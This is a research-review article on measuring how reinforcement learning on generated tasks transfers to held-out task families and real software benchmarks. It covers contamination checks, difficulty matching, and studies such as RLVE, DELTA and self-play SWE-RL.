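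Researchers can hold out a whole family of tasks, so that the model never trains on the template used to generate the test tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues tested models either on a withheld task from the category they had trained on, such as algebra, or on tasks from a different category. Researchers can also split tasks by smaller differences, such as which string functions they use.

Task families from a single team still share habits of phrasing and answer format. Testing on another team's generator removes most of these shared habits, but both teams may well have included the same puzzle, such as Sudoku, so the researcher still has to check for overlap.

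### Why new seeds are a weak test

Some generators can repeat problems, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that generated tasks remove concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical. In one of Zeng and colleagues' families, the model has to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to N that meet certain conditions, one of which is coming after a given ordering in dictionary order. At difficulty d, N is d + 3 and only the given ordering varies, so there are 3! = 6 possible problems at difficulty 0 and 24 at difficulty 1. A training run could easily cover them all, and new seeds at those difficulties would then only repeat problems from training.

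Another weakness of coding tasks is that different prompts can have the same solution. Suppose a template asks for a function that returns the k-th largest number in a list, and varies k and the story around it. Ten thousand seeds could give ten thousand different prompts, but one short program solves them all once k is filled in. A high score on new seeds would show only that the model can recall that program. The grid family is only slightly better, because choosing three rules per task from a list of ten gives just 120 combinations.

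### Searching for duplicates

The usual check looks for text that appears in both the training data and the test set. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports a search of the models' training data for runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in any of 208 benchmarks. Even in the most affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents contained a match.

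Text matching can flag code that was not copied from a benchmark. For *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, researchers removed every file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 of 404,720 files, but 380 of those matched the same common way of splitting a list in PHP. The researchers judged that most of the removed files were not copied solutions.

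Missed duplicates are a bigger problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, whatever the wording. They searched the data behind Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. For each benchmark problem, they found the training items with the most similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and had a language model judge whether each pair shared a solution. All the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. None of the standard decontamination methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Together, the methods removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP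 pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to one half of MBPP and tested it on both halves. When it trained on exact copies of the problems, its score rose 17 points on the half it had seen and 9 points on the other. When it trained on reworked problems with the same solutions, its score rose 2 points on the first half and 7 on the second. Across their experiments, the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. The model learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning might have a different effect. But the gains on the unseen half show that removing duplicates of the test tasks is not enough, because a model can also learn what problems from one source tend to be like. Detecting this requires a test from a different source.

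Generated coding tasks allow a more direct search for duplicates because they come with reference solutions and tests. If the tasks use the same inputs and outputs, a researcher can run each training task's solution against each test task's checks. If a solution passes, the two tasks are the same in practice, even if their prompts look different. This search misses pairs that differ by one constant, such as finding the k-th largest number for different values of k, so it works best alongside a judge like the one Spiesberger and colleagues used.

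### A full example: RLVE

In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues test models on both held-out problem generators and outside benchmarks. They chose the 50 held-out generators at random from 400 and spread each one's 50 test problems evenly over difficulties 0 to 4, for 2,500 problems in all. From the other 350 they built four training collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 generators, each containing the smaller ones. The first collection had only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added classic problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

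They trained four models separately on each collection, with the same training setup. All four models scored higher on the held-out families with each larger collection. Even one generator can supply endless problems, so the improvement came from variety rather than the amount of data. An earlier project had also found that more environments help, but Zeng and colleagues point out that it had not ensured that the test families were absent from training.

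Judging by their names, four held-out families have close variants in the largest training collection: a Skyscraper puzzle, a Countdown number game, a stack-sorting task and a minimum spanning tree problem. These four supply 200 of the 2,500 test problems, so they could account for at most 8 points of any rise. None of the variants is in the collection of 16, so they cannot explain the improvement up to that point. Holding out whole groups of related families would show how much the variants contributed to the last step.

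For the outside test, Zeng and colleagues trained on all 400 generators, so no family was held out. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR. About 1,100 more GPU hours on the generated tasks raised its average over six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more hours of its original training raised it by only 0.49. They also trained OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned by imitation but had no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning. The table gives the gains in points, calculated from the scores they published with their code.

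| Benchmark | Subject | Gain from ProRL | Gain from OpenThinker3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| OMEGA-500 | Mathematics | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| BBEH | Logical reasoning | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1.6 | 5.9 |

ProRL improved least on programming, from 25.9% to 27.5%, while OpenThinker3 made its second-largest gain there, from 28.2% to 34.1%. ProRL's earlier training had included coding problems, which may be why it had less to gain. The programming score is pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, while the other five scores are averages over single attempts.

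The training tasks involved no software work. Many came from programming competitions, but the model had to work out the answer to a particular case in text, without running a program. Zeng and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to multiply by hand. Surprisingly, this practice helped the model write code, raising its LiveCodeBench score by 5.9 points. But LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems, so the gain does not show that the model would be better at fixing bugs in a repository.

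### Choosing the real-world set

The safest real tasks are newer than the base model and any model that wrote the generated tasks, filtered them or supplied worked examples, since each of these models could pass on something it had seen. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a competition programming model, uses LiveCodeBench problems dated from August 2024 to May 2025. Its base model, Qwen3-14B, came out at the end of April 2025, when nearly all of the problems were already public, so the dates cannot rule out contamination.

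In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on 7,249 real GitHub tasks from a collection called SWE-rebench, and kept the later May and June batches for testing. Using only recent tasks makes the test sets small. The published percentages fit about 40 tasks in each batch, so one task changes the score by about 2.5 points. New tasks have also been checked less and may have faults that nobody has found yet.

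The test repositories should also be new to the model. Training on one bug in a project exposes the model to the project's file layout, naming and tests, which may help it fix other bugs there. This matters most for generators that insert bugs into real repositories, because the training tasks contain the project's code. Splitting by date does not prevent the problem, since the same project can supply training tasks in March and test tasks in May.

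Finally, developers should not use the real-world set to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep. Golubev and colleagues monitored training with 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 GitHub issues, and then reported the final score on the full set. A tenth of the tasks in that final test were therefore ones they had already used to track progress. The May and June batches are a cleaner test because they were not used this way.

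### Keeping the conditions constant

If the test conditions change along with the tasks, the gap in scores will include the effect of both. The harness, prompt format, turn and token limits, and grading rule should therefore stay the same wherever possible.

The turn limit alone can have a large effect on measured transfer. In *Endless Terminals*, the trained Qwen3-8B ran out of turns on about 20 of the 89 real tasks. If a higher limit let it finish five of these and changed no other result, its score on real tasks would rise from 6.7% to 12.4%, the level gap would narrow from 52.3 to 46.6 points, and the transfer ratio would double from 0.34 to 0.69.

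Published comparisons sometimes change a model's training and its limits at the same time. Golubev and colleagues trained in two stages, and for the second they doubled the turn limit and raised the context length, the amount of text the model can take into account, from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. The model scored 0.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than on the May tasks after the first stage, and 4.0 points higher after the second. It had also trained for longer and on harder problems, so it is unclear from these figures how much the new limits contributed. Testing both versions of the model under both sets of limits would separate the effects. Nous Research avoided this problem when it tracked its model's progress over 120 training steps. It tested each version with a limit of 40,000 tokens, even though the training limit rose from 32,000 to 40,000 partway through.

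Prompt format matters because models partly learn how to use the harness. Golubev and colleagues' base model solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it wrote badly formatted commands. Training it on its own successful attempts, before any reinforcement learning, raised that to about 20%. If the generated test set used the command format from training and the real one did not, learning the format would raise only the generated score, and the gap would look like poor transfer.

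Grading rules often differ between training and testing. In Zeng and colleagues' sorting tasks, a list of ten numbers with nine in the right place earns a reward of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, where a pass-or-fail test would give zero. Stojanovski and colleagues add 0.2 to the training reward for correct formatting. Average training reward is therefore not a success rate, and subtracting a real-world score from it is meaningless.

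The test sets cannot always share one harness, because a number puzzle needs one written answer while a repository task needs tools and many turns. In that case each test set can have its own harness, as long as it stays the same before and after training and for every model compared. The gap in absolute scores between test sets will still include the effect of the different harnesses, but much of that effect should cancel when the researcher compares gains from training.

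### Matching difficulty

Even under identical conditions, one test set may be harder than another. A generator's difficulty levels are little help in checking this, because they aren't comparable across task families. At level 4, one of Zeng and colleagues' families involves finding a path through a graph with seven points, and another involves finding the minimum of a polynomial of degree ten. When they trained models on 256 families together, the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across families.

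Researchers can instead measure difficulty with reference models that have not trained on the generator's tasks. They run several of these models on both sets in the same harness, then either select tasks so that the models score the same on both sets or use the difference in scores as a baseline. Golubev and colleagues' results give an example, although both of their sets contain real tasks. They ran six other models in their own harness. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with their own model in the last two rows.

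| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 15.8 | 19.0 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.4 | 21.8 | −1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.8 | 24.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.8 | 27.3 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | 46.9 | 41.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, before training | 11.4 | 14.5 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, after training | 39.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |

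On average, the six reference models score almost the same on both sets, but the four weaker models do better on the May tasks and the two stronger ones do better on SWE-bench Verified. The baseline therefore has to come from models of similar ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-72B scored 3.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than on the May tasks, and after training it scored 4.0 points higher, a change of 7.1 points. The same difference changes by 6.0 points between Llama-4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, whose scores are roughly those of Qwen2.5-72B before and after training. Most of the change may therefore reflect greater ability rather than overfitting to something in SWE-bench Verified. The remaining 1.1 points are equivalent to less than half of one May task.

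This baseline is only approximate. SWE-bench Verified has been public for longer, and if the stronger reference models had been trained on some of its tasks, their scores would reflect contamination as well as difficulty. The measured gap in difficulty between two sets can also depend on the reference model. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched their geometry tasks from easy to hard settings, o3-mini's score dropped by 33.1% and DeepSeek-R1's by only 11.8%.

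Test sets with the same average success rate can also contain different mixes of tasks. For example, a model might solve every task in one set half the time, while in another set it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on both, but a small improvement in ability could raise the first score considerably and leave the second unchanged. Running the reference models several times on each task and matching the full distribution of success rates across the sets reduces this problem. Some of the problem remains because two tasks that are equally hard for the reference models may need different skills, and the training may have taught only the skills for one of them.

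## How far do learned skills reach within generated tasks?

Researchers who write both the training tasks and the test tasks can control how the two differ. They can make the problems harder, combine two familiar features or change the underlying rule, and measure how much each change reduces the gains from training. Four studies have done this with small open models. In all of them, the gains carry over to new examples of a familiar kind and often weaken beyond that, though it is not obvious what counts as familiar.

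### Harder versions of the same task

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a benchmark of generated programming tasks. In one part, each prompt describes a scene of bouncing balls, such as a small polygon (the "ball") moving inside a slowly turning triangular container. The model has to write a function that returns the position of every ball at any time t. A physics engine supplies the correct positions, and a program earns a reward only if it passes the check at every time tested.

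The scenes come in six families: a rotating ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers and several balls. Each family has difficulty settings. In the gravity family, Basic scenes have containers with three or four sides, balls moving at 200 to 400 metres per second and very weak gravity. Hard ones have smaller containers with seven or eight sides, speeds of 800 to 1,000 metres per second and gravity that pulls at an angle. The ball hits the walls far more often in Hard scenes, and a small error in one bounce throws off all the later ones.

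Sun and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 Basic tasks from each family. For most of the first 200 steps it solved almost nothing, and then its success rate on the training tasks jumped to about 70%. After 300 steps they tested it on new scenes, 100 per family at each difficulty.

| Difficulty of the test scenes | Tasks solved after training (%) |
|---|---|
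| Basic, as in training | 70–85 |
| Easy | 50–75 |
| Medium | 15–50 |
| Hard | Single digits |

The model had rarely solved the harder scenes before training, so these scores are almost entirely gains from training. The midpoints of the ranges give transfer ratios of roughly 0.8 for Easy, 0.4 for Medium and at most 0.1 for Hard.

It is hard to tell how much of this decline reflects a failure to generalise, because the harder scenes are difficult even for a model that never specialised in the Basic ones. GPT-5, a much stronger model, solved about 80% of Basic scenes with several balls but only about 10% of Medium ones. An oracle, here a second copy of the small model trained directly on Hard scenes, would show how much better a model of this size could do.

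Xi and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in their five text environments, none of which involves coding. WebShop is the simulated shop mentioned earlier, SearchQA is question answering with a search engine, TextCraft is a game about crafting items, AlfWorld consists of household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world with simple errands. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved them. They then trained one copy of the model on the easy tasks and another on the hard tasks. The table shows both copies' percentage scores on hard test tasks. The last column is the gain from training on easy tasks divided by the gain from training on hard tasks.

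| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| AlfWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

In three of the environments, training on easy tasks gave more than 90% of the improvement that training on hard ones did, probably because easy and hard tasks share the same commands and feedback. An agent that has learned to use the shop's search box and buttons can use them for both simple and complicated purchases. But a harder bouncing-ball scene requires a more accurate program, which an agent may not learn to write by practicing on Basic scenes. Tasks can therefore be harder in at least two ways, and the loss measured for one is of little use in predicting the loss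 for the other.

### New combinations and new kinds of solution

Sun and colleagues call the move to harder scenes an exploratory shift. They also tested two other kinds of shift, using a classification based on Margaret Boden's work on creativity. A compositional shift combines features that appeared only separately in training. For example, the training scenes include containers that rotate and containers that move, and a test scene has a container that does both. A transformative shift requires a different way of solving the problem.

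On unseen combinations at Basic difficulty, the model solved 60% to 70% of the tasks after training, up from almost none before, and did nearly as well as on the kinds of scene it had trained on. Sun and colleagues had found much weaker results for combined skills on OMEGA, an earlier benchmark of mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to the structure of code, because a programmer can often merge the code for two features, whereas combining two mathematical methods may take a new idea. A simpler possible explanation is that the model, having trained on all six families together, learned to write one general simulator that handles whatever features a scene lists, so new combinations required nothing new.

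Their example of a transformative shift is a ball that bounces back and forth in a perfectly regular pattern. Suppose the ball travels between two polygons with n sides, one inside the other, that rotate together at angular speed ω. If it takes a time t to cross the gap, the pattern repeats when

ω × t = k × 2π / n

for some whole number k. With hexagons and a crossing time of half a second, for example, the polygons could turn by 60 degrees every half second. Each time the ball arrives, a side is then facing it squarely, just as before. Someone who notices this can replace the whole simulation with a short formula. The trained model scored near zero on tasks of this type.

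Sun and colleagues conclude that the model cannot discover qualitatively new solutions. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because an accurate general simulator would get the regular scenes right without detecting any pattern. The model's programs may have been only approximately correct. The checker allows an error of 50 pixels by default, and the regular scenes are tested at evenly spaced times over several bounces, when small errors have had time to build up. These tests also have their own prompt mode. Running a known correct simulator on the same tasks would show whether they require a new idea.

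### Skills the model lacked before training

The near-zero scores raise the question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a skill the model lacks entirely. Yue and colleagues (2025), whom Sun and colleagues cite, argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do with enough attempts. Another part of DELTA tests this with tasks unlikely to resemble anything in a model's earlier training.

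These tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for the game and wrote 14 new families of puzzles. In the HAS family, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. A program in this language can read and remove the colour at the front of the tape, choose its next step based on that colour, and add a colour at the end.

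This is difficult because a colour that breaks one attempt at the sequence may start another. In one of the untrained model's answers, the factory rejects a robot as soon as it reads a wrong colour. If the tape reads blue, blue, red, red, red, the factory rejects it at the second blue, even though the tape contains the required sequence. The trained model's program treats the second blue as a possible new start and keeps reading.

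Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from this family (a pass@128 of 0%). After training on 742 other puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. The usual pass-or-fail reward could not have worked from the start, because a model learns nothing from puzzles it always fails. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of test cases it passed. After about 100 steps, it occasionally produced complete solutions, and they switched to the pass-or-fail reward. Its score stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

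This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a new procedure, at least in this language. It doesn't show that the procedure applies widely, because all the test puzzles belong to the training family and, as with the k-th largest number, one general method solves them all. On a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape, the recipe raised partial credit a little, but the model never produced a complete solution.

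In another experiment with these puzzles, Sun and colleagues prepared the model for HAS by training it on other families instead of giving partial credit. Two copies started with the same basic puzzles. One was then trained on REGEX, where the tape must match a pattern such as one or more repeats of blue, red, blue. The other was trained on COMPR, where the colours stand for binary digits and the number must exceed a threshold. The REGEX copy went on to master HAS almost completely, while the COMPR copy never got beyond a low score. The two families are about equally difficult, so in this case transfer depended much more on a shared method than on similar difficulty. REGEX and HAS both involve keeping track of a partly matched pattern, and COMPR mostly does not.

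### When the model abandons a method that works

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses a task that makes it possible to see what a model does differently when its score falls, which the score alone does not show. The prompt contains a short Python function that turns one string of digits into another, along with one of its outputs. The model must find several different inputs that produce this output, working in text without running the code. Pang and Wang compare this to tracing a bug from a wrong result back to its cause.

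One of Pang and Wang's functions replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. If a two-digit input gives the output 22, its digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct. Pang and Wang call this approach derivation. The alternative is enumeration, guessing complete strings and checking each one. There are 100 possible strings with two digits and 100 million with eight.

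Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 tasks made from 18 functions. Every task asked for two inputs, and the outputs had four to six digits. The first test kept these settings but used six functions that were not in the training tasks. Pang and Wang call this test in-distribution, but the new functions make it a mild out-of-distribution test in the sense used here. They deliberately chose test functions that share building blocks with the training functions.

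Four more test sets, each with 1,024 tasks, differed more from the training tasks. One asked for three to six answers, another used outputs of six to ten digits, and a third did both. The last used functions that return a string one digit longer or shorter than the input, whereas every training function keeps the length the same. The model had scored about 91% on the first test. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when it had to give more answers, but fell to 6% on the functions that change the length.

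When the problem looked different, the model also often failed to use derivation, the working method it had learned. Pang and Wang had another model, Gemini-3.0-Flash, label each answer as derivation or enumeration, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 answers. The share using derivation fell from 85% on the first test to less than half on the three hardest sets. Most failures on those sets were long runs of guessing that continued until the model reached its limit of about 8,000 tokens.

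### Changing what the reward favours

Pang and Wang repaired much of this by adding a different kind of function to the training. Each output of the new functions comes from only one input, whereas several inputs to the original functions give the same output. For example, one new function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. A model that guesses a four-digit input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but a model that works backwards from the output gets the answer in a few steps. These tasks made up half of the new training mixture.

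At first sight they should not help, because they ask for a single answer and the tests ask for several. Pang and Wang explain the effect by how much each step of an answer narrows the search. If M of N possible strings are correct, finding one takes

log₂(N / M) bits of information

A random guess at a four-digit string with one correct answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which corresponds to log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. With 16 correct answers, a guess is 16 times as likely to succeed, and the figure falls to 9.3 bits.

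The reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still favour better steps along the way. Let p be the model's chance of eventually succeeding from a given point in its answer. Each step changes p by some amount Δp, and for a simple pass-or-fail reward R these changes add up to

R − p₀ = Δp₁ + Δp₂ + … + Δp_T

where p₀ is the chance of success at the start and T is the number of steps. If an attempt begins with a 25% chance and succeeds, its steps have together added 0.75. A line that works out three digits from an equation may add a lot, while a failed guess adds almost nothing. The training method gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, but Pang and Wang prove that, averaged over many attempts, each step is strengthened approximately in proportion to its own Δp. One-to-one tasks widen the difference between the two methods, since guessing so rarely pays.

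The table compares the two mixtures on the functions that change the length, averaged over three training runs.

| Training functions | Accuracy (%) | Answers using derivation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one only | 5.3 | 48.3 |
| Half one-to-one | 21.7 | 93.3 |

The new mixture almost completely restored the model's use of derivation, but nearly four fifths of the lost accuracy was still missing. A model can choose the right method and still make mistakes carrying it out. When Pang and Wang raised the share of one-to-one tasks to three quarters, the model used derivation even more often but became less accurate. In a sample of 128 problems, execution errors rose from 24% to 33%. The model, which had practised less at finding several solutions to one problem, also sometimes gave fewer answers than the prompt asked for.

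Pang and Wang also checked whether greater variety alone could explain the improvement. They added more many-to-one functions until there were as many functions in total as in the mixed training, and the model did no better. More task families did help in *RLVE*, but those families probably called for many different methods, whereas Pang and Wang's extra functions rewarded much the same behaviour as the original ones.

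Both models scored 91% to 92% on the first test, so a developer who looked only at that test would see no reason to prefer either, although one was about four times as accurate as the other on the largest shift. The test did not reveal this difference, even though all its functions were held out, because its tasks were short and similar enough for either model to do well. The developer would have found the difference by reading the models' answers on harder tasks.

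Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict the method from each model's internal activations. For the model trained only on many-to-one functions, its predictions beat chance before the model had written any reasoning, whereas for the other model they did so only after it had begun to analyse the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model may commit to a method too early, which would fit its failure to adjust to unfamiliar functions.

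### Other subjects

Tests so far have measured transfer only within one type of task. Stojanovski and colleagues used their library of generators to test transfer between categories, such as algebra and games. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category each and tested them on tasks they had not trained on.

After training on other tasks in the same category, the average score on a held-out task rose in all five categories, by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition, which covers pattern-finding tasks. Each test had 50 problems and each experiment had three runs, so the gains in games and cognition amount to about five and three more correct answers out of 150.

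Training in one category sometimes raised scores in another by much more. Training on algorithms raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised the cognition score by 13.3 points. Some scores fell slightly. For example, training on either algebra or games lowered the score on abstract grid puzzles by about 2 points.

The algebra gains from training on algorithms and from training on algebra are not comparable, because the two experiments used different algebra tests, with starting scores of about 5% and 24%. Stojanovski and colleagues interpret gains in one category from training on another as evidence of general reasoning skills, but part of the improvement could come from learning to format answers correctly. The reward rose sharply at the start of training, partly because the models quickly earned the bonus for correct formatting.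 If the untrained model lost marks because the checker could not parse its answers, training in any category would raise its scores in all of them.

The results for games make this more plausible. The model trained on games stopped improving on them early, yet it gained 21.8 points in algebra. It might have learned something about handling constraints, as Stojanovski and colleagues propose, or mainly how to finish an answer in the expected form. Training a copy of the model with rewards only for formatting would help separate the two explanations.

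Two models trained on generated mathematics were also tested on two established benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, both models gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error of either score. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only 1.1. The measured benefit of the same kind of generated data can therefore vary widely with the model trained on it.

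### Other environments

When an agent moves to a new environment, the commands and feedback change as well as the task. The table shows how many points Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost in each environment after training in only one. The bold diagonal shows the gain in the training environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Average of the other four |
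|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **57.9** | 2.1 | 7.1 | −2.4 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| SearchQA | 18.5 | **14.9** | 1.6 | −9.8 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 9.7 | 1.0 | **47.3** | 4.9 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| AlfWorld | 5.7 | −1.6 | 2.5 | **65.4** | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | 5.6 | 1.6 | **21.8** | −3.2 |

Averaged over the five training environments, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. Most of the average gains outside the training environment are small but positive. The ratio for the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model is about 0.07.

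Individual results differ widely from the averages. Training in SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than it raised the SearchQA score, but lowered its AlfWorld score by 9.8 points. Xi and colleagues found that in WebShop, the untrained model tended to paste the entire instruction into the search box. After training in SearchQA, it wrote more focused queries and picked out the relevant details from long pages. These skills help in both environments, although one involves trivia questions and the other shopping.

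Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect. The model gained 21.79 points on BabyAI but lost an average of 3.23 on the other four environments. Nearly all of the loss came from WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%, while its scores on the other three rose by an average of 1.8 points. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list and then chose invalid actions where there was none. If so, the agent learned a habit that helps on every training task but harms performance elsewhere.

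The same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the larger model's loss, unless the smaller model had less to lose. A single unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the loss either, because the WebShop score also fell when Xi and colleagues added BabyAI training to copies that had already trained in TextCraft, AlfWorld or SearchQA. The drops were 15.3, 8.6 and 2.7 points, respectively.

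The damage appeared only when WebShop was missing from the training. A model trained in WebShop first and BabyAI second kept its WebShop score of about 86%. A model trained in the opposite order reached 84%, so the habit was not hard to unlearn. Developers can protect a skill by training on it, but they can't do this for environments they haven't thought to include.

### Where the studies agree, and how far they can be trusted

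The studies agree most clearly that transfer depends on whether the method learned in training still works and whether the model still uses it. This explains why the model handled new combinations of ball scenes better than harder scenes, why training on REGEX prepared it for HAS but training on COMPR did not, and why search practice helped with shopping. Neither a task's subject nor its difficulty reliably predicts transfer. To predict it, a researcher needs to know what behaviour the training tasks reward and whether the same behaviour succeeds in the test.

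The studies also show that success on tasks close to the training tasks poorly predicts success on more distant ones. Pang and Wang's two models tied on the test closest to the training tasks but differed widely on the furthest. In Xi and colleagues' table, training in AlfWorld produced the largest gain in the training environment itself, 65.4 points, but one of the smallest average gains in other environments. A test at an intermediate distance is useful only if it includes the kind of change the model will face later.

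Exact percentages from these experiments should not be applied to other models. Most of the results come from Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the MATH results show that another model family can respond quite differently. Pang and Wang also chose their model because the effect was visible in it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on their nearest test after training, too low to study a change of method. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after just 20 steps, before the training had changed its behaviour much. Larger models might keep a good method under shifts where these models lose it, or they might fail in the same way on longer problems.

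Few of the experiments repeat the training itself. Sun and colleagues average each DELTA score over four runs of the test, but their published settings list a single random seed for training. Xi and colleagues give one result for each combination of model and environment. Pang and Wang trained their two main models three times each, and their main finding held every time. The large differences in the other studies are unlikely to be due to chance, but a gain or loss of two or three points could easily be.

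The tasks also differ from real software work. Stojanovski and colleagues have only two generators that involve code, and they report no transfer results for either. Pang and Wang's model reads code and answers with digits. DELTA is the only study in which the model writes programs, and each program is a small, self-contained solution to a fully specified problem. None of the four studies requires a model to find the relevant file in a large project, work out what a vague bug report means or avoid breaking code that someone else wrote.

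## How much of the improvement reaches real software tasks?

Most published attempts to train a model on generated tasks make it better at fixing real bugs, with gains ranging from about one percentage point to more than 30. The largest gains come from supervised training, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's recorded solutions, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

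Nearly all the studies test on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, or both. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from 12 popular Python projects. SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks, was designed to be harder and closer to commercial software. Both contain some faulty tasks, which adds error to every score below.

### Why copied solutions are separate evidence

In supervised training, researchers record a stronger model (the teacher) attempting the tasks, usually discard the failed attempts, and train the student model to reproduce the rest. The student can pick up how the teacher searches a codebase, edits files and checks its work, almost regardless of which tasks the teacher was doing.

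In one experiment, the improvement depended heavily on which teacher model the student learned from. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B separately on three teachers' successful attempts to fix similar collections of bugs. The student scored 25.0% on SWE-bench Verified before training, 49.9% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's attempts, 31.4% after training on GPT-5's, and 21.6% after training on GPT-4o's. GPT-5 had solved more of the bugs than Claude, but Sonwane and colleagues suspect that its attempts were less useful for training because it wrote so little explanation alongside its commands.

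The automatic check also matters less in supervised training than in RLVR. In *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), student models learned about equally well from a teacher's attempts whether or not the resulting patches matched the intended change. RLVR depends entirely on the check, so a generator with unreliable checks could work well for supervised training and badly for RLVR.

### Reinforcement learning on inserted bugs

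The largest gain from reinforcement learning alone comes from self-play, in which a model makes its own tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives one model two roles. As the injector, the model explores a real repository, works out how to run the tests, breaks some of the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it receives the broken repository and the missing tests, and must write a patch that passes them. The researchers supply only the repository and the software it depends on.

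Automatic checks reject a bug unless tests that used to pass now fail, and unless every file the injector changed contributes to the failure. The injector's reward then depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that fix the bug:

```
reward = −1          if the bug fails the checks
         −0.8        if the solver always or never fixes it
         1 − 1.8 s   otherwise
```

The injector earns a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes in one attempt out of eight, but only 0.1 for a bug that the solver fixes half the time. It therefore learns to make bugs that the solver can fix only occasionally, and these have to get harder as the solver improves. The solver's failed repairs also become new bugs, so it has to fix mistakes layered on top of earlier ones.

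Wei and colleagues started from CWM-sft, a version of a Meta coding model saved before its reinforcement learning. Self-play training raised its scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. During training, the solver saw only tests. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, so the improvement carried over to tasks presented in a different way.

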